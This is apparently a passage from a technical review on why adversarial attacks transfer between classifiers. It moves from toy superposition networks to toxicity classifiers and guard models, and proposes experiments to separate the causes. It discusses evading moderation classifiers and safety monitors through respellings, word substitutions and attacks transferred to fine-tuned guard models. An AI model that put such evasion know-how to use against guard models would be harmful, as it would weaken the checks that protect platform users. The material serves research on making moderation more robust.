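In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, each class's readout direction nearly coincides with the direction of its inputs. The overlaps between these directions therefore largely determine the scores, and two networks with similar overlaps compute almost the same function. The 98 percent transfer rate shows that correlated data can lead separately trained networks to the same function, including its errors. Because the task contains no misleading patterns, shared interference is enough to produce transfer in a toy model. A high transfer rate in a real model could have another cause.

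Gupta and colleagues also compared attacks on inputs with attacks that add a perturbation directly to a layer's activations. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the inputs worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they weren't made for. Attacks on the activations worked on the network they were made for but mostly failed on the others.

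Their theory explains the failure. If the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, a perturbation copied from one to the other is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With $H$ dimensions, its effect has an average size of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of what it was in the first network. For a layer with 768 dimensions, that is about 3 percent.

These failures could occur even if the classifiers had identical interference patterns, because rotation preserves the overlaps but stops a copied internal attack from working. To test for shared interference, researchers have to compare the overlaps themselves.

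Language models gave similar results. Internal attacks failed between models that different developers had trained, but consistently transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on different data. For the same text, the activations of any two of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The attacks' strength varied greatly between random seeds, which limits how precisely the rates can be compared.

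These attacks on activations show how much of a model's internal arrangement survives fine-tuning, though they don't threaten a platform directly, because its users can't alter activations. A company that adapts a public guard model to its own policy should therefore expect text attacks made on the public version to transfer to the adapted one, even if it trains on private data. Gupta and colleagues did not test guard models, however.

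Text attacks seemed to transfer better between models with a common origin, though that alone didn't determine whether they transferred. Gupta and colleagues developed attacks against pairs of models that accept both text and images, then tried them on 14 others. A single attack could succeed on none of the test prompts with one model and on all of them with another. Transfer tended to be stronger between models built on the same family of language model, while sharing the component that processes images made little or no difference. Models in one family have similar weights, tokenisers and pretraining data, so this result can't separate the effects of the three.

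### An experiment to separate the causes

High transfer doesn't show what caused it, since all four explanations predict it for models with similar data and a common origin. Edits that remove the hate from a post can also produce high transfer, because every good classifier will change its label, and a study that doesn't check the meaning will count this as perfect transfer. Human checks are therefore even more important here than in attacks on a single model.

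Stevinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which decorrelating features reduced transfer. This is closer to a test because the researchers changed the networks. But networks with less correlated features may also rely on different patterns in the data, so the fragile-pattern account also predicts less transfer.

Existing networks offer an easy first test of why attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps between classes regardless of the random seed. When they fine-tuned a network already trained on millions of other images, the classes were evenly spaced in the final layer, but their order varied with the seed. Attacks should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks if transfer depends on overlap in the final layer, and well if it depends on a common origin. A high transfer rate wouldn't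 rule out interference in earlier layers, where the networks still share most of their weights.

Researchers could test why attacks transfer between moderation classifiers by training two pairs of them. The classifiers in the first pair would start from the same pretrained network but learn from separate collections of posts, labelled under the same policy. Those in the second pair would learn from the same posts but start from separately pretrained networks. Attacks should transfer more often within the second pair if fragile patterns in the labelled posts are the main cause, and more often within the first if the shared starting network matters more.

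To test the interference explanation, researchers can train a third pair of classifiers on the same posts and from the same starting network, but make one of them overlap its categories differently. The new overlaps must change the scores, because if the readout cancelled them, every attack would work as before. If interference explains transfer, attacks between the categories whose overlaps changed, such as from hate to political argument, should transfer less often, while other attacks should transfer about as often as before. The other explanations don't predict this difference. The test needs a classifier with several categories, such as Llama Guard 2, because one with only two labels, toxic and harmless, has no other categories to compare.

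For each pair of classifiers, the transfer rate should count only violating posts that both classifiers caught before the attack and that readers still consider violations afterwards. The researchers would also need to test posts with random edits of the same size and subtract the share that evades the second classifier. Otherwise, a classifier that fails under any disturbance, as the cloud vision services did under noise, would appear to share a weakness with every model it is paired with.

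## Which findings from simplified models hold for production systems

An attack can transfer between two models that fail for different reasons, so a successful transfer does not show that an explanation of one model's failures applies to the other. A cause found in a toy model explains a moderation classifier's failures only if it is also present in the classifier, accounts for a substantial share of the classifier's failures, and changes the failure rate when altered.

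Presence is the easiest of these conditions to establish and the least informative. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes. To support claims near the explanation end, researchers have to intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Finding overlapping features in a guard model would therefore be weak evidence about evasion until someone reduced the overlap and attacked the model again.

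The change in the failure rate also gives an estimate of the share. If $F_0$ is the failure rate with the cause in place and $F_1$ the rate after its removal, the share is

$$A = \frac{F_0 - F_1}{F_0}.$$

The table applies this to three experiments from earlier sections. For the toxicity classifier, failure means recall lost to the alterations.

| System | What the researchers changed | Failure before | Failure after | Share removed |
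|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network with two dimensions | Four classes per dimension reduced to one | 89% | 1% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | Final bottleneck widened from 2 to 10 dimensions | 80% | 85% | None |
| Toxicity classifier using word counts | Disguised words added to the training data | 48 points | 19 points | 60% |

The toy figure is probably a little high, because a task with more classes is also harder. The vision transformer's final layer clearly had overlap, but reducing the overlap didn't help. The word-count classifier, whose only input is words, meets all three conditions, at least for the attack that Kurita and colleagues used.

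A share of zero doesn't always mean a cause is harmless. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Suppose a post can evade a classifier with two edits that exploit interference or three that exploit spelling. Removing the interference makes no difference to an attacker allowed three edits, but it stops one allowed only two. Shares also don't have to add up to 100 percent. If an evasion needs both a fragile pattern and a nearby boundary, removing either one prevents it, so each appears to account for the whole failure.

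### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Toy models leave out much of what a moderation system contains. Stevinson and colleagues' formula for the best attack applies to a linear network, where the same perturbation is best for every input with a given source and target class. In a deep network the gradient changes from post to post, so the formula holds at most for small changes around each post. Their nonlinear version of the toy network is only a weak test of whether the formula extends to deep networks, because its one nonlinear step is at the output and the compressed layer stays linear.

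Nonlinear steps also affect how much harm overlap does. Suppose a layer stores an insult and a compliment in one dimension as $h = a_1 - a_2$, and the next layer reads the insult as $h$ and the compliment as $-h$, replacing negative values with zero. A post with only an insult of strength 0.5 gives $h = 0.5$, and both readings are correct. If the post also contains a compliment of strength 0.5, $h$ is 0 and both readings are zero. According to Shi and colleagues, this nonlinear readout recovers two features almost perfectly once they are sparse enough, whereas a linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. So even in nonlinear networks, overlap can be harmless on ordinary posts and harmful on unusual combinations. But a classifier that gives friendly words a negative weight would make the same mistake without any overlap.

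Treating text as a continuous input is a bigger simplification. The attack that Furniturewala and Zubiaga used calculates a damaging shift in the embeddings, but then has to move each shifted embedding to the nearest one that belongs to a real token, which loses much of the intended effect. If the available substitutes lay in random directions from the original word in a 768-dimensional space, the best of ten would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the most damaging direction, and the best of 100 about 0.09. Real substitutes are not random, and replacing a word moves its embedding much further than a typical perturbation in a toy model, so such attacks can still succeed. But a tiny shift in the embeddings that fools a classifier doesn't prove that a readable post would fool it.

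Researchers also have to estimate the features of a trained network, and convincing estimates can be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a simple readout can detect every pair of inputs that occur together in suitable random one-layer networks, so being able to read a feature from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. They also cite sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Researchers who find that attacks on a guard model follow the overlaps between its estimated features should therefore repeat the analysis with random directions. Some features may not be directions at all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cites evidence that networks can arrange concepts of time in a circle.

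Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks are vulnerable when they have more classes than dimensions, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't always produce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes small transformers that reverse a sequence of symbols. Researchers could compress one from 45 dimensions to about 12, but compressing it further harmed its performance instead of packing more features into the remaining dimensions. The paper suggests that this task uses most of its features on every input, while superposition needs features that are usually absent. Features of posts are probably sparse enough, since few posts mention any particular group or insult. But the repair used in the toy networks, giving every class its own dimension, may be impossible for a language model with far more features than any practical layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that this control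 tests the mechanism but doesn't provide non-overlapping features for a network of fixed width.

Attacks on toy models also target a fixed model, while platforms retrain theirs. In the toy networks with independent inputs, only 5 percent of attacks worked on a network trained from another random seed. Retraining such a network from a new seed would defeat most old attacks without removing the interference that caused them. If old attacks succeed less often after a platform updates its classifier, that is poor evidence that the platform has fixed the cause.

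The data also change, so an arrangement of features that causes few errors on the training data can cause many more in live traffic. In the earlier example with three categories, the damaging combination was so rare that correcting the overlap would have barely reduced the training loss. If that combination spread because it evaded the classifier, and reviewers labelled the posts correctly, correcting the overlap would reduce the loss more in the next round of training.

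Attacks on simplified models also assume more access than a platform's users have, since even those that don't use the model's weights need its output scores. Production classifiers may have the same weakness, but results from simplified models don't show how many attempts an ordinary user would need to find it. Full access is a realistic assumption only for guard models that anyone can download.

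A platform may run several classifiers. Leong took 49 altered prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe and compared DeBERTa's scores with those of a second classifier. Disagreement between the two exposed 37 of the prompts when the second classifier was Llama Guard and 46 when it was Text-Moderation. These attacks had targeted only DeBERTa, but in a separate test, an attacker with access to the weights of two closely related models got both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe. Findings about one classifier therefore overstate what gets past a pipeline, by an amount that depends on whether the attacker can target every classifier in it.

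### Two labels and hundreds of dimensions

Moderation classifiers differ most from the toy networks at the output layer. The argument below is deduced from the structure of these models, not from experiments.

A typical text classifier computes one score for "toxic" and one for "not toxic", and chooses the higher. With readout directions $w_T$ and $w_N$, only the difference between the scores affects the decision:

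$$z_T - z_N = (w_T - w_N)\cdot h + (b_T - b_N).$$

The classifier's decision therefore depends on a single direction, $u = w_T - w_N$. BERT's final layer has 768 dimensions, which is more than enough to represent two labels without superposition.

Measuring the overlap between the two labels would not help either. The three classifiers below use the same constants. They have only two dimensions, to keep the arithmetic short.

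| $w_T$ | $w_N$ | Cosine similarity | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| (11, 10) | (10, 11) | 0.995 | (1, −1) |

All three make the same decision on every input and are vulnerable to the same attacks, although the directions of their labels range from opposite to almost identical.

The test that Stevinson and colleagues ran on image classifiers also doesn't work for classifiers with few labels. They correlated the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the classes other than the source and target. A classifier with two labels has no other classes, and one with four has only two. A correlation across two classes is always 1 or −1, unless the predicted or actual effects are the same for both, in which case it is undefined. A meaningful test needs at least five classes, and preferably many more.

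Interference could still affect a classifier with two labels, but it would have to arise among the features that earlier layers compute. If the final activations are a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, then

$$u \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(u \cdot v_i).$$

A feature such as the topic of gardening should ideally have $u \cdot v_i = 0$. If its direction overlaps with $u$, mentioning gardening changes the toxicity score. The overlap could also occur in an earlier layer, where mentioning gardening interferes with detecting an insult before the signal reaches the output.

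Earlier layers do seem crowded in at least one small language model, Pythia-70M. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of effective features in an early layer at 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption, which describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. Either estimate means more than ten effective features per neuron. That makes interference possible, but the paper didn't test attacks on this model, so it provides no evidence that the crowding causes errors.

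Classifiers with many categories are more like the toy models. The commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses scores about a hundred concepts. Its design is not public, but CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, is a rough comparison. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a vision transformer 100 dimensions for those classes, the average overlap was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.34. With 20 dimensions, the overlap rose to 0.16 and the correlation to 0.61. An image classifier with hundreds of dimensions could therefore have little overlap between categories, unless training confines its activations to far fewer dimensions than the layer has.

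A generative guard model seems to be the opposite case. Llama 3 8B, the kind of language model from which developers build guard models, has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, or about 31 tokens per dimension. The tokens' readout directions have to overlap. But the verdict depends mainly on two of them, because

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = e^{\,z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}}.$$

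No other token appears in this ratio, so an attack's side effect on the score of "banana" doesn't change the comparison, however much "banana" overlaps with "unsafe". Researchers could repeat the correlation test with the unused tokens as the other classes, but a high correlation would mostly describe side effects on words that don't affect the verdict.

The rest of the vocabulary does matter when the model produces neither expected word, because the surrounding software then has to handle the reply. Leong found that three reasoning models, used as safety monitors, gave no valid score for any of 100 inputs when he limited their output to 16 tokens. Their hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, and software can treat the resulting empty reply as a default score. None of the explanations of adversarial examples covers this failure, and a platform can prevent it by treating an empty reply as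 an error.

### The evidence from toy models to platforms

The table shows how well the evidence supports each explanation in increasingly realistic systems. "Demonstrated" means that an experiment or calculation isolated the cause, and "consistent" means that results fit the explanation but don't rule out a rival. For distribution shift, "contradicted" means that small changes caused failures even though the training and test data came from the same source. "Not researched" means that no literature search was done for that entry, so internal studies of closed production classifiers may exist.

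| System | Interference | Geometry | Fragile patterns | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated by calculation | Contradicted as a full explanation |
| Small image network | Contradicted as the main cause in the final layer, mixed elsewhere | Consistent | Demonstrated for part of the failures | Contradicted as a full explanation |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | Not tested | Mixed | Consistent | Demonstrated for unaltered text |
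| Open guard model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Consistent |
| Commercial API | Not researched | Not researched | Consistent | Not researched |
| Whole platform | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

The evidence for interference is strongest in toy models and already weaker in image networks. Experiments on image networks conflict on whether robust networks have less superposition, and on two-class tasks, which resemble toxicity detection most closely, adversarial training increased the number of effective features. Furniturewala and Zubiaga silenced attention heads and found that this changed how often stored attacks worked, but they didn't measure features or their overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that the mechanism persists in large models because the number of useful concepts grows along with the capacity to store them, but they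 leave testing this in frontier networks to future work.

The evidence for fragile patterns extends further. The relabelling experiments isolated them in image networks, and reliance on familiar spellings was enough to explain the failures of a word-count classifier. For neural text classifiers, the evidence is consistent with fragile patterns but does not establish them, because retraining on disguised words could help in more than one way. Perspective and AutoMod also depended heavily on particular words, but so would a hand-written word list.

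The geometric explanation is hard to test on text because it predicts failure for almost any classifier with a small error rate. Howe and colleagues found mixed results, with larger and more accurate models harder to fool on film reviews but not on word lengths. Distribution shift clearly lowers accuracy on new prompts, but that doesn't mean it causes small edits to defeat a classifier on familiar ones.

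The table leaves out the transfer of attacks from BERT to Llama Guard 2, which doesn't favour any one explanation.

### An experiment on a real moderation model

Researchers could compare the explanations by varying a moderation model's width, training data and input normalisation independently, then running new attacks against each version. Two settings for each factor would give eight versions. Researchers could use an open guard model, or a platform could use its own classifier.

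Width is the most difficult to change, because a wider language model needs its own pretraining and usually differs in other ways too. An easier method is to insert bottleneck layers before fine-tuning, as Stevinson and colleagues did with images, but to put them in early and middle layers as well as at the end. A narrow bottleneck also makes a classifier less capable in general, so researchers should record its accuracy on posts with ordinary typing errors. They should also measure the overlap between its estimated features, because the experiment hasn't tested interference if the overlap doesn't change.

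Researchers could check the result by changing superposition without changing the width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks. Dropout also reduced accuracy, so this test needs the same controls. The paper proposes changing the network's activation function as another way to limit superposition.

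One version of the training data would contain posts as users wrote them. The other would have the same number of posts and the same share of violations, but with altered spellings in both violating and harmless posts so that odd spelling doesn't predict abuse.

Input normalisation converts text to a standard form before classification, for example by restoring usual spellings, but it can introduce errors. In an example from Furniturewala and Zubiaga, a classifier labelled a harmless sentence about immigration toxic after "USA" became "us". Converting all text to lower case also makes the abbreviation "US" look like the pronoun. All versions of the classifier should therefore use thresholds at which they wrongly flag the same share of harmless posts.

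The researchers should also test every version on posts from the training period and from a later month. The explanations then make different predictions about evasion:

| What the researchers change | Interference | Geometry | Fragile patterns | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More room in the layers | Falls as overlap falls | Falls only if errors on random edits fall | Little change | Little change |
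| Altered spellings in training | Falls only if overlap falls | Falls only if errors on random edits fall | Falls for those kinds of spelling | Falls if live posts use them |
| Input normalisation | Little change for synonyms | Falls because fewer distinct versions remain | Falls for respellings, not for added friendly words | Falls for new spellings |
| Test posts from a later month | Little change | Little change | Little change | Rises |

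The geometric account predicts how much normalisation should help. In the earlier example, a 20-word post with ten acceptable variants for each word had 19,000 versions with two changed words. If normalisation leaves only three distinct variants per word, the number falls to $190 \times 3^2 = 1{,}710$. If the classifier errs independently on one in every 10,000 versions, the chance that at least one gets through drops from 85 to 16 percent, even though the classifier's error rate is unchanged.

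Every version needs new attacks, some that use the weights and some that don't, with the same number of attempts for each version. The attacks should draw their replacement words from several language models. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used BERT to suggest words for attacks on both BERT and RoBERTa, and they warn that this may understate RoBERTa's vulnerability. The choice of words could therefore explain part of the gap between the two models' failure rates on Jigsaw. Recording the fewest edits that work on each post would show improvements that a test with a single limit on edits can miss.

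Human judges should then check that the altered posts still break the rules, without knowing which version missed them. As in the transfer tests, each version's evasion rate should include only violations that it caught before the attack.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with at least two pretrained networks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that BERT's most vulnerable attention head was the same whether the model was trained on Jigsaw or ToxiGen, and the same was true of RoBERTa. Each model has 144 heads, so a match by chance would occur less than 1 percent of the time for each. Part of the weakness may therefore come from pretraining, and an experiment that changed only the moderation data would not reveal this.

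The need for human judgment limits the size of such a study. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in evasion from 40 to 30 percent takes about 350 posts on each side of a comparison. Every version is used in all three comparisons (width, data and normalisation), so about 90 posts per version would be enough. Accounting for differences between random seeds would raise that number. Detecting an interaction of the same size, where one change matters more when another is also made, takes about four times as many posts.

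Measuring how width and training data interact would be especially useful. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. If this overlap is why respellings work, a wide enough classifier should resist them even without altered spellings in its training data. If the classifier has instead learned to rely on the usual spelling, respelled posts will evade the wide version about as often as the narrow one.
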